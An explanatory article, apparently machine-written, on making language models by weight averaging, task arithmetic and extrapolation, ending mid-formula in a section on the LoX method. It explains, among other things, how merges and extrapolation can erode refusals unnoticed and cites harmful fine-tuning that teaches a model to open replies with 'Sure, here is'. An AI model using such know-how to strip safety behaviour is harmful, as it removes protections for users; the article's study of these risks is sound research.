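# Behavioral risks of models made by weight extrapolation, interpolation and arithmetic

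## What does it mean to make a model by arithmetic on weights?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, but developers can also change them directly with arithmetic. They can average the weights of two models, or take the change in weights from a round of training and scale it up, reverse it or add it to another model. A synthetic model is a model whose final weights come from such arithmetic, with no training afterwards. Its parent models are the trained models that went into it. A synthetic model has the same format as its parents and takes the same amount of compute to run, but its behavior is less certain because any tests the developers ran on the parents were on different weights.

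Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model, and it is now a common step in building language models. Most published experiments on its risks use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and many of these models have about 7 billion weights. Results at that size may not hold for the largest models.

### Weights, checkpoints and training

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent. A program runs the model on a batch of examples and measures the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the next batch. After very many of these steps,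 the developer has a base model, which can continue text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as medical questions or programming exercises. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, typically using example answers and pairs of answers that raters have ranked. It works much like any other fine-tuning and changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so arithmetic aimed at one skill can also disrupt refusals.

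### The task vector and the line through two models

Two checkpoints of one model are lists of equal length in the same order, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other entry by entry. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference a name. If θ0 stands for the weights before a fine-tuning and θ1 for the weights after it, the task vector is

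τ = θ1 − θ0

and every point on the straight line through the two models has the form

θ0 + λτ

where the coefficient λ gives the position on the line. Take a model with only two weights. Before fine-tuning they are θ0 = (1.0, 2.0) and afterwards θ1 = (1.2, 1.9), so τ = (0.2, −0.1).

| λ | Weights | What the point is |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.8, 2.1) | Negation: the change, applied backwards |
| 0 | (1.0, 2.0) | The model before fine-tuning |
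| 0.5 | (1.1, 1.95) | Interpolation: the midpoint, or plain average |
| 1 | (1.2, 1.9) | The model after fine-tuning |
| 1.5 | (1.3, 1.85) | Extrapolation: half as much change again |

A real model has billions of weights, and each goes through the same calculation, normally with the same λ.

Training produced only two of the five models in the table, those at λ = 0 and λ = 1. It moved the weights from one to the other in many small steps, along a winding path that need not pass through the midpoint. Interpolation means using a λ between 0 and 1. Extrapolation means using a λ above 1, beyond the trained model, or below 0, behind the starting model. Both terms refer here to the position of the weights, not to whether a user's question resembles the training data, which is the more familiar sense of "extrapolation" in machine learning.

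### Negation, addition and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues tested three operations on task vectors. The new weights are always θ0 + λτ, where τ is some combination of task vectors. They chose λ by trying values on validation examples set aside from training.

Negation subtracts a task vector to remove a behavior. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the original model's rate of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on ordinary encyclopedia text.

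Two comparisons make this result more convincing. A random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the effect depends on the direction of τ and not just on disturbing the weights. Training the model in reverse, to raise its loss on toxic text, eliminated toxic outputs but pushed perplexity above ten billion, which means the model could no longer predict ordinary English. Negation did about as well on image classifiers. In the largest one tested, average accuracy on the eight tasks it was meant to forget fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

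These results are impressive for a subtraction, but the finding that little else changed rests on one control task per experiment. Side effects that did not affect performance on encyclopedia text or ImageNet would have gone unnoticed.

Adding task vectors combines skills. The team fine-tuned copies of one image classifier separately on the eight tasks and added the task vectors in pairs. On average, the combined model kept 98.9% of the accuracy that the two fine-tuned models had on their own tasks. With all eight vectors added, the best model kept 91.2%. The team also tried to improve a fine-tuned text model with task vectors from other people's models. They searched 427 candidates on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and raised average accuracy on four language tasks from 78.1% to 78.6%. A gain of half a point after such a wide search is weak evidence that borrowed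 vectors are useful, though it does show that they need not do harm.

Analogy applies to tasks that fit the pattern "A is to B as C is to D". The combination τC + (τB − τA) approximates the task vector for D without training on D. One experiment used this method to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labeled Yelp reviews. The team took the task vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added the vector for plain text prediction on Yelp and subtracted the vector for plain text prediction on Amazon. For a mid-sized text model, accuracy on Yelp was 92.3% with training on Amazon labels alone, 93.0% with the analogy and 93.4% with training on Yelp labels. The gain is small, but the model did get better at a task without labeled examples of it, and that possibility matters for safety testing.

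### Four merging recipes

Later work has produced dozens of ways to combine models, and four of them come up often. A second fine-tuning of the two-weight model helps show how these four differ. Suppose it ends at θ2 = (0.9, 2.3), so its task vector is (−0.1, 0.3).

**Linear averaging** takes a weighted mean of the parents, entry by entry, and people often call the result a soup. The equal average of θ1 and θ2 is (1.05, 2.1). *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a paper on Thai finance models, notes that when the mixing weights sum to 1, a weighted average of models equals the base model plus the same weighted average of their task vectors. Averaging and task arithmetic are therefore the same operation at different scales. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) gives the scales for k models, where λ = 1/k produces the mean and λ = 1 produces the full sum.

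The scale of the task vectors affects whether the new model lies between the trained models or outside them. The average of θ1 and θ2 lies between the two, but the full sum, θ0 + τ1 + τ2 = (1.1, 2.2), lies outside the triangle that the three trained models form. Adding task vectors at full strength is therefore a kind of extrapolation, even if each vector has a coefficient of only 1.

**SLERP**, or spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the reason: a straight average of two lists that point in different directions is shorter than its parents, and the shrinkage can damage the model. With Ω for the angle between the lists θA and θB, and α for the position between them, the blend is

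[sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θA + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θB

For small angles, the SLERP path is almost a straight line. Halfway between θ0 and θ1 in the toy example, SLERP gives roughly (1.101, 1.952), while the plain average gives (1.1, 1.95).

**TIES** reduces the extent to which changes cancel when models are merged. In the example, one fine-tuning raised the first weight by 0.2 and the other lowered it by 0.1, so adding the changes leaves an increase of only 0.1. TIES trims each task vector to its largest entries, finds the sign of the sum of the remaining changes to each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. With no trimming and λ = 1, the toy merge is (1.2, 2.3), which takes its first weight from one parent and its second from the other.

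**DARE**, short for "drop and rescale", sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the total change about the same on average. Developers then add the resulting vectors or pass them to TIES. If p is 0.9, each remaining change becomes ten times as large as the one training made, so those weights end up far past their trained values even if the model as a whole looks like an ordinary merge. Unless the developer fixes the random seed, two runs of the same recipe produce different models.

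More elaborate recipes do not reliably work better than simpler ones. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) notes that linear averaging can beat DARE combined with TIES, depending on the models and settings. All four recipes need parent models with the same architecture, and in practice the parents must also descend from the same base model.

### What "no training data supported it" means

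Each parent of a synthetic model was trained on data, but no data were used to check or correct the synthetic model's own weights. During the parent's training, gradient descent repeatedly measured the loss on data and adjusted the weights to reduce it. If a step made the model worse at something the data covered, later steps tended to push the weights back. The synthetic model's weights come from a formula that contains no term for how the model behaves.

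That is as true of the midpoint (1.1, 1.95) as of the extrapolation (1.3, 1.85). Interpolation often works, for reasons related to the shape of the loss between the parents. But the arithmetic does not guarantee that a blend of two known models will work or be safe, so it takes an experiment to find out.

Makers of synthetic models usually use data at a later stage, when they try several values of λ or of the mixing weights and keep the ones that score best. This selection is much weaker than training, because choosing λ means setting one number for billions of weights. It can reject a model that fails a test the maker thought to run, but it cannot repair an individual fault.

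Being unsupported is also a matter of degree, and depends on how far a model's weights lie from points where the gradient was measured in training. Even an ordinary trained model is one step past the last such point. The base version of A.X K2, a language model with 688 billion weights from the Korean company SK Telecom, is a little further away. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers averaged the last six checkpoints of pretraining, which were 25 training steps apart and together spanned about 8 billion tokens out of some 8.2 trillion. Strictly speaking, no data supported that average, but it lies among points that training had just visited, and the developers found it consistently better than any single checkpoint in the window. A blend of a programming model and a medical model whose training runs diverged thousands of steps earlier has much less nearby evidence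 behind it, and an extrapolation to λ = 3 may have even less. How far the weights can be from measured points before the model gets worse has to be tested.

### Who makes synthetic models, and why

*Command A* (2025), from the Canadian company Cohere, gives the fullest account of why developers combine model weights. Cohere trained separate expert models for code, safety, mathematics, long documents and other domains, then averaged them. This let teams work in parallel, each with its own data and settings, and let Cohere rebalance the final model by averaging again instead of retraining. The company also averaged runs that differed only in their random seeds, to reduce noise, and blended experts with an earlier model to recover abilities lost during specialization. It tried SLERP and task vectors but saw no significant improvement over linear averaging with coefficients that its engineers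 found by hand and by brute-force search.

Cohere also found that raising an expert's share in the merge usually improved performance in that expert's domain, but the losses in other domains were "much less predictable". Its developers had 500 separate metrics to track, and they summed up the problem in a heading, "Merging is cheap, evaluation is expensive". Before release, they trained the merged model further, a step they call polishing, to repair artifacts of merging and align the model with human preferences. Because of this extra training, Command A is not strictly a synthetic model, although its developers relied on synthetic models throughout.

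Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how one such model, with 3 billion weights, was made. Late in development, the team noticed that the model had become worse at handling long texts. They traced the loss to an earlier stage of training on reasoning. The final preference training had not helped, since its examples stopped at 24,000 tokens. Instead of training again, they averaged the checkpoints from preference training, then mixed 90% of that average with 10% of an older checkpoint that still handled long texts well. On the line from the older checkpoint to the newer average, this is λ = 0.9. The blend recovered the base model's score on a long-text benchmark for inputs up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face released it with no further training. Because the older checkpoint dated from before preference training, the blend also undid a tenth of the change that later training had made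 to the weights. The announcement discusses test results for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and languages, but does not discuss refusals.

Liquid AI, an American company, did something similar with LFM2-VL-3B, a small model that handles images and text. According to *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the company trained several candidates on slightly different data mixtures, picked the ones that scored best on an internal benchmark, and shipped a linear merge of them as the final checkpoint. Only the base model of A.X K2 is synthetic, because SK Telecom trained the chat version further.

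Smaller teams use merging to adapt a model to a language. *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) describes using SLERP to blend Portuguese fine-tunes with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models that the series is based on. Not everyone who tries merging adopts it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares many averages of late checkpoints and reports that an equal average of the last 13 ranked best overall, with small gains in German, but the team kept an unmerged checkpoint as its main base model.

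Hobbyists and independent researchers also merge models, and cost probably matters most to them. Merging needs no training data and little computing power, and free software such as MergeKit, which Hugging Face and the Amadeus-Verbo team also used, lets users specify a merge in a short configuration file. Many public models are available to merge. For one set of experiments in *Model Merging* (2026), the researchers collected 27 public fine-tunings of a single base model, Mistral-7B. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models.

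The number of merged models is harder to establish. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges "considerably more rare" than other ways of deriving one model from another, such as fine-tuning or compression, but they give no total. Any count from their data would be a minimum, because it would include only merges whose uploaders had declared the parent models. If a model has no declared parents, someone downloading it cannot tell from the listing whether its weights came from training or from arithmetic on other models' weights.

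## Why can untrained weights work at all, and what sets the limit?

Almost any list of seven billion numbers would make a useless language model, yet the weights that developers get by averaging or extrapolating from trained models often work. The usual explanation uses the loss landscape, which gives the loss on a given set of data for every possible setting of the weights. Models work where the loss is low, so a synthetic model works if the arithmetic lands in a low region. For interpolation, experiments show fairly well when this happens. The case for extrapolation depends on a short calculus argument whose assumptions are easily violated.

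### Straight lines with low loss

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. They then tested 30 evenly spaced blends on the line between the finished copies. The barrier is the amount by which the worst blend's error exceeds the average error of the two ends:

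barrier = max E((1 − λ)θA + λθB) − ½[E(θA) + E(θB)]

Here E is the error, and the maximum runs over λ from 0 to 1. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, which Frankle and colleagues took to mean under two percentage points. Many later papers use the loss instead of the error.

When the copies split before any training, only the smallest network, a digit classifier, passed the test. In the others, the error along the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, although both ends worked well. ResNet-20, a small network, passed once the copies shared just the first 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 passed once they shared about 20%. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so for two of the networks the team repeated the test with a full-length training run after the split and got the same results.

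Two models fine-tuned from the same base model share all of pretraining and split only very late in training. Song and Zheng call this shared pretraining the most important factor behind linear connectivity in large language models.

### What a shared start prevents

The order of the neurons inside a network is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starts may therefore learn the same features in different positions, in which case averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons.

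*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) reports that shuffling the 8,960 neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, changed the block's output by no more than rounding error. But the cosine similarity between the shuffled weights and those of the model's instruction-trained version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning normally leaves neurons in place, so parents from the same base model usually have their neurons in matching order.

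Researchers can also reorder the neurons after training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) identifies two settings where linear connectivity is commonly found, shared early training and this kind of alignment. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have other interchangeable parts besides neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the matching to those parts, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies such methods to public models from separate training runs. Most people who merge models avoid the need for alignment by choosing parents with a common base.

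The effect of changing a network's weights depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) aligned pairs of separately trained image classifiers and moved one a tenth of the way toward the other. In networks 16 times the standard width, this raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. A step of the same size in a random direction did not improve accuracy. When they extended the random line to five times the distance between the two networks, accuracy stayed level for a short stretch and then dropped sharply. A trained network can evidently tolerate small random changes to its weights, but not large ones.

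### Evidence from language models

Wang also measured loss along the line from instruct models back to their base models, using short passages of encyclopedia text. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models, the loss never rose above the instruct model's. It fell steadily toward the base model, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats. (A rise of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability, on average.)

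Three other models did much worse. The loss rose by 2.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B, and by 6.7 and 7.8 nats for the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Coder and Math versions had gone through continued pretraining on large specialized datasets. Each of the three models descends from the base model at the other end of its line.

These rises probably overstate the barriers. The loss is highest near the base end, at least for Llama-3.2-1B and on average for the other two, yet a real base model should predict ordinary text well. Wang describes interpolating only the transformer blocks, which would leave the input and output layers at their fine-tuned values and make the base end a mixture of two models. The results still show that a common ancestor does not make the parts of two models interchangeable.

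In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of each of three models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, then scored them on general knowledge, mathematics, code and refusals. Scores barely changed up to a certain amount of noise, a region the team calls a basin, and then collapsed. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score intact at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Basins were wider in larger models, while a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights got worse gradually. Larger models may therefore tolerate weight arithmetic better, although a trend among small models is weak evidence about the largest ones.

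Random directions did the least damage of those the team tested. When the team searched for the most damaging direction, a very small step along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between the two. The line from Qwen2.5-7B toward one of its official fine-tuned versions looked much like a random direction, but the line toward a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, had a narrower basin with steeper sides.

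Chen and colleagues also prove a limit, which they describe as loose, on how much damage a weight change of a given size can do. Their example is a model with a safety score of 0.9 and random noise of 0.003 added to each weight. By those numbers, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 once the weights have moved a total distance of about 0.004 in the worst direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, the random noise alone has a total length of about 250. A developer therefore cannot certify a merge by measuring how far the weights moved.

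### The argument for going further

Interpolation has a trained model at each end of the line, while extrapolation has nothing beyond λ = 1. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, give a reason to try it anyway. They start with a checkpoint θ0 from before preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, and a checkpoint θ1 from after it. The difference Δθ = θ1 − θ0 is the task vector τ. They add a further fraction α of it, which puts the new model at λ = 1 + α. If S is a score for good behavior, then for a small step

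S(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ S(θ1) + α∇S(θ1)·Δθ

The gradient ∇S(θ1) lists how fast the score rises as each weight increases. The dot product multiplies each slope by the change training made to that weight and adds the results. In the two-weight model from earlier, Δθ = (0.2, −0.1). If the slopes at θ1 were (2, 1), the dot product would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and a further half step would raise the score by about 0.15.

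The extra step therefore helps if the score was still rising along Δθ when training stopped. This is plausible because preference training usually rewards a high score but penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting behavior. At the best compromise the two slopes cancel, so if the penalty is still growing in that direction, the score must be too. Zheng and colleagues add that preference data give a noisy training signal, which can also leave a model short of its best score. Their method, ExPO, raised benchmark scores for all twelve chat models they tried. But developers often include the penalty because they do not fully trust the score, and extrapolation moves the model past the point where the penalty held it.

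The argument makes three assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The step is small.** Zheng and colleagues ask for αΔθ to be much shorter than θ1. That is a weak safeguard, because a short step in a bad direction can ruin a model. What matters is how quickly the slopes change along the way.
- **The score is still rising.** If training reached the peak, the slope is zero and a further step gains nothing. If training went past the peak, every further step makes the score worse.
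- **The difference points the right way.** Δθ contains everything that training changed, including accidental habits. If the preference data favored long answers, extrapolation will make answers longer still, an example that Zheng and colleagues give themselves. A judge with the same taste for length would count this as progress.

Each score also has its own slopes with respect to the weights, so an argument that more extrapolation will make a model more helpful does not show whether the model will still refuse harmful requests.

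### How curvature makes a model overshoot

The first-order formula treats the score as a straight line, so it predicts that a longer step always gains more. The next term in the expansion corrects this:

S(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ S(θ1) + α∇S(θ1)·Δθ + ½α²ΔθᵀHΔθ

H is the table of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes with the weights. If the score curves downward along the line, the last term is negative. Its size grows with the square of α, so it eventually outweighs the gain from the first-order term.

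On a single line through two models, the same idea reduces to a curve in λ. Measured from the starting model, the score is

s(λ) = aλ − bλ²/2

where a is the slope at λ = 0 and b is the rate at which the slope falls. The peak is at λ = a/b. Extrapolation helps at first if a is greater than b, but by λ = 2a/b − 1 the score is back to its value at λ = 1.

Now suppose a developer cares about two scores. Helpfulness has a = 3 and b = 2, and refusal of harmful requests has a = 2.2 and b = 2. These values are made up for illustration.

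| λ | Helpfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 1.1 | 2.09 | 1.21 |
| 1.2 | 2.16 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Helpfulness peaks at λ = 1.5 and refusal at λ = 1.1. A developer who tries several values and keeps the most helpful model will choose 1.5, which lowers the refusal score from 1.20 at λ = 1 to 1.05. Checking the slope at λ = 1 would not prevent this, because refusal is still rising there and the first-order formula predicts a score of 1.30 at λ = 1.5.

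Helpfulness is also nearly flat close to its peak. Stopping at λ = 1.2 would give almost two thirds of the possible gain in helpfulness without reducing refusal. At λ = 2, helpfulness is the same as at λ = 1 but refusal has fallen by two thirds, so a developer who measured only helpfulness could not tell the two models apart.

Real scores may not follow such smooth curves. Chen and colleagues found pass-or-fail scores that stay level and then collapse. Refusals can disappear in the same way at the edge of a safety basin, the region of weights where a model still refuses. A quadratic fitted to a few points on the level part would miss the drop.

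### Why added task vectors interfere

A network is not linear in its weights, because its input passes through many layers and weights in different layers multiply one another. If it were linear, the effect of adding several task vectors would be predictable, because it would equal the sum of their separate effects.

Merging two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network with one input x, two weights and output w1·w2·x outputs x when its weights are (1, 1). One fine-tuning adds (1, −0.5) to these weights and reaches (2, 0.5), and another adds (−0.5, 1) and reaches (0.5, 2). Both fine-tuned networks still output x. Adding both task vectors to the starting weights gives (1.5, 1.5), which outputs 2.25x. Averaging the two fine-tuned networks gives (1.25, 1.25), which outputs about 1.56x.

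For two task vectors in a real network, the second-order version is

effect of (τ1 + τ2) ≈ effect of τ1 + effect of τ2 + τ1ᵀHτ2

The last term, the interference, appears only when both vectors are present, so no test of either parent alone can measure it. It is small if the vectors are short, the landscape is flat in their directions, or they change weights that do not affect each other much. Parents from a common base are more likely to meet the first two conditions.

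Two vectors have one such term and eight have 28, one for each pair. This may partly explain why Ilharco and colleagues' merged image classifiers lost more accuracy with eight task vectors than with two. In bad cases, the interference may contribute to merging collapse, where a merged model loses much of what its parent models could do.

### Does a common base guarantee a good blend?

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, make a strong claim about one popular kind of merge. They blend an instruct model, which answers directly, with a thinking model, which writes out its reasoning first. Their Proposition 1 states that if both descend from the same base model, then for every λ between 0 and 1

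L(θλ) ≤ max{L(θinstruct), L(θthinking)} + ε

where L is the loss on the task and ε is a small tolerance. The proof has three steps. Fine-tuned models stay in the same basin as their base model, a basin is a connected region of low loss, and so the straight line between two points in it stays inside.

The last step does not follow, because a connected basin could be shaped like a horseshoe, and a straight line between the tips of a horseshoe leaves it. The proof covers this gap by assuming that the basin is approximately convex, meaning that straight lines between its points stay inside, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Yang and colleagues also present the first step as a theorem, but it comes from experiments on image models. They never give ε a value, and with a large enough ε the inequality holds for any pair of models.

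The general rule behind the proof has counterexamples. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied fine-tunings of BERT, an early language model, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models had the same pretrained start and training data and differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the starting weights of a small output layer. Some pairs still had large loss barriers between them. The models fell into clusters, with low loss on the lines between models in the same cluster and a barrier between clusters.

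Yang and colleagues also take the cosine similarity between their two models, which is above 0.99 in every layer, as a sign of linear connectivity. But Llama-3.2-1B and its base model are just as similar by that measure, and Wang found a rise of 2.7 nats between them, though his method is subject to the doubt already mentioned.

The experiments support the proposition better than the proof does. Yang and colleagues blended two Qwen3 models, an instruct model and a thinking model, each with 4 billion weights, and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 78.4% for the instruct model and 88.2% for the thinking model. The blends averaged 81.0% at λ = 0.3, 85.3% at 0.5 and 89.9% at 0.7. No blend did worse than the weaker parent, so the proposition seems to be right for this pair and this kind of task.

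Although accuracy changed smoothly, the share of replies with explicit thinking rose sharply in the middle of the line, from 0% at λ = 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The accuracy scores don't show where this change happened.

### Why low average loss can hide unsafe behavior

Suppose that the proposition were true with a very small ε. It would still be a statement about an average. If a fraction p of the test data is of some rare kind, the average loss is

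L = (1 − p)Lcommon + pLrare

If rare examples make up a fraction p of the test data and the loss on all other examples stays the same, the loss on the rare examples can rise by ε/p while the average loss rises by only ε. For example, if harmful requests make up one example in a thousand and the average loss rises by 0.01 nats, the loss on harmful requests could have risen by 10 nats. If the test data contain no harmful requests, as with encyclopedia text or mathematics problems, the average loss places no limit on the loss on harmful requests.

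Testing the loss only on harmful requests would not fully solve this, because the loss is also an average over tokens. In a hypothetical safe reply of 200 tokens, the first token might settle whether the model refuses. An average rise of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over the reply. If the whole rise falls on the first token, the model's chance of opening with a refusal drops from 99% to about 13%. Chen and colleagues describe a similar weakness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for ten steps, and it learned to open its replies with "Sure, here is". Safety collapsed along the direction in which this training moved the weights, while scores for general knowledge, mathematics and code changed little. They also found that measures based on likelihood, as the loss is, change smoothly even where pass-or-fail scores drop abruptly.

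*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which is not about safety, reports on 100 fine-tunings of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their scores varied widely on sentences designed to catch shortcuts. For instance, a model that only compares words may decide that "the nurse called the pilot" implies "the pilot called the nurse".

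Juneja and colleagues used these models in their own experiments and found that many of the ones that took the shortcut were well connected to each other. Loss on the standard test stays low along the whole line between two such models, so the pair would pass a check for linear connectivity even though both models fail on the same kind of sentence.

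## What happens when a change is pushed past the point where training stopped?

Extending a training change takes only a few lines of code, and modest extrapolation has often raised benchmark scores. With larger extrapolations, side effects tend to outgrow the benefits, and eventually the model stops producing sensible text. The point where this happens varies so much between models that nobody has a reliable rule for predicting it.

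### Twelve chat models, no further training

Much of this work goes back to ExPO, whose first-order argument appeared in the previous section. Zheng and colleagues applied it to twelve open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 70 billion weights, choosing models whose developers had published both the finished version and the checkpoint from before preference training. For each model, they tried four or five values of λ between 1.1 and 1.5 and kept the one whose answers scored highest with a reward model, a separate network that estimates how much people would like an answer.

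The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4. InternLM2-20B had the largest gain in win rate, 10.1 points, from 36.1% to 46.2%. However, the GPT-4 judge tends to pick longer answers, so AlpacaEval also gives a win rate corrected for length. On that measure InternLM2-20B gained only 2.4 points, and the largest gain for any model was 4.5. The average gain across the twelve models was 4.4 points before the correction and 2.1 after it. Longer answers could therefore account for about half of the average gain.

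Seven of the twelve models did best at λ = 1.5, the highest value tried, so the search did not find the point where extrapolation stops helping them.

Zheng and colleagues also ran six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The average score rose slightly for most models, which they take as a sign that ExPO doesn't change a model's underlying abilities. But some individual scores changed a lot. Salesforce's version of Llama 3, which had the best length-corrected win rate of the twelve models after extrapolation, fell from 67.3% to 59.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Zephyr-7B-beta rose from 11.4% to 27.3% on the same problems. λ was chosen for both models using a reward model's scores, which did not show that one had become worse at arithmetic and the other better.

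None of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues recommend additional safety training before deployment, but they did not check how extrapolation affected refusals. Extrapolation could have made refusals stronger or weaker, depending on what each model learned about such requests from the preference data.

### Extrapolating from a short training run

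In a more controlled experiment, the team trained one 7-billion-weight model several times from the same starting checkpoint, each time on a different share of one preference dataset. They then extrapolated each trained model. The starting checkpoint had a length-corrected win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of data | Win rate after training | Best λ found | Win rate after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
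| 5% | 9.1% | 26 | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 9 | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 1.5 | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 20.2% |

Extrapolation raised the score of the model trained on 20% of the data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the fully trained model's 17.3%. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, reports a similar result for a model that stopped after 20% of the training steps. It is probably fairer to compare the model trained on 20% of the data with the fully trained model after extrapolation, which reached 20.2%. That difference is small and might disappear if the experiment were repeated.

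λ multiplies the original weight change, so how far it moves the weights depends on the size of that change. Training on 5% of the data had hardly altered the model's win rate and presumably had not moved its weights far, so a λ of 26 could move them less than a λ of 1.5 applied to a much larger change. A limit such as "never go above 1.5" therefore means little without the size of the original change.

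The 40% run gained only 2 points. Zheng and colleagues suspect that by then the model had learned to use length as a shortcut, since the preferred answers in the data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. Even a very small extrapolation made this model's answers much longer, and the reward did not keep rising with length. Their explanation is reasonable, but the full run, which used all of the same data, still gained nearly 3 points.

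A better checkpoint can evidently give a worse direction for extrapolation. With the 20% share, the team also tried training harder on the same data, using a higher learning rate and, separately, more passes. Both changes improved the trained model a little, but they lowered the best reward that extrapolation could reach and made answers grow longer at smaller extrapolation steps.

### Pairs that did not work

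Every success so far has used a checkpoint and a model trained further from it on human preferences. Zheng and colleagues also tried other pairs of models, with λ between 1.1 and 1.5.

Two instruction-tuned Mistral models with different base models collapsed easily under extrapolation, as expected from the earlier results on shared starting points. Extrapolating from a base model past its own instruction-tuned version made answers worse. The team thinks this is because instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers and does not steadily push it toward answers that people prefer.

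Extrapolating past the newer of two releases also brought no gain for OpenChat or Google's Gemma. In each pair, the developers seem to have trained the newer release separately instead of continuing from the older one. The newer release may well be better, but quality could peak partway along the line between the two models' weights and already be falling at the newer model. Users often cannot tell how two releases are related. Google, for example, had not disclosed whether its two Gemma models began from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

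### Why side effects grow with the intended change

Suppose that a task vector is τ = u + s, where u improves a model's answers and s makes them longer. Multiplying by λ gives

λτ = λu + λs

so no choice of λ extends the improvement without extending the length. Subtracting s first would help, but a developer would have to know what s was.

Extrapolation tends to worsen the balance that training reached between quality and side effects, because quality levels off and many side effects do not. In the made-up helpfulness curve from the previous section, moving from λ = 1 to λ = 1.5 raises the score from 2.00 to 2.25, a gain of 12.5%. A side effect proportional to λ grows by 50% over the same range. Beyond the peak, helpfulness falls while the side effect keeps growing.

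Length is an easy side effect to notice because a program can count tokens. If the preference data also rewarded flattery or refusals of harmless questions, extrapolation should amplify those too, but a developer would have to test for them to find out.

Extrapolation also enlarges the noise that individual training batches add to the change. Several later methods try to remove this noise by extending only the strongest directions in the change.

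### LoX: extending only part of the safety update

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model often weakens its refusals, even if the new data are harmless. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose amplifying the safety update before releasing the model, so that later fine-tuning has more to undo.

They work on each weight matrix separately. Let ΔW be the change that safety training made to a matrix W_base. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces, each with its own direction, and ranks them by size. Proj_k(ΔW) keeps the k largest pieces and drops the others. The new matrix is

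W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α·Proj_k(ΔW)

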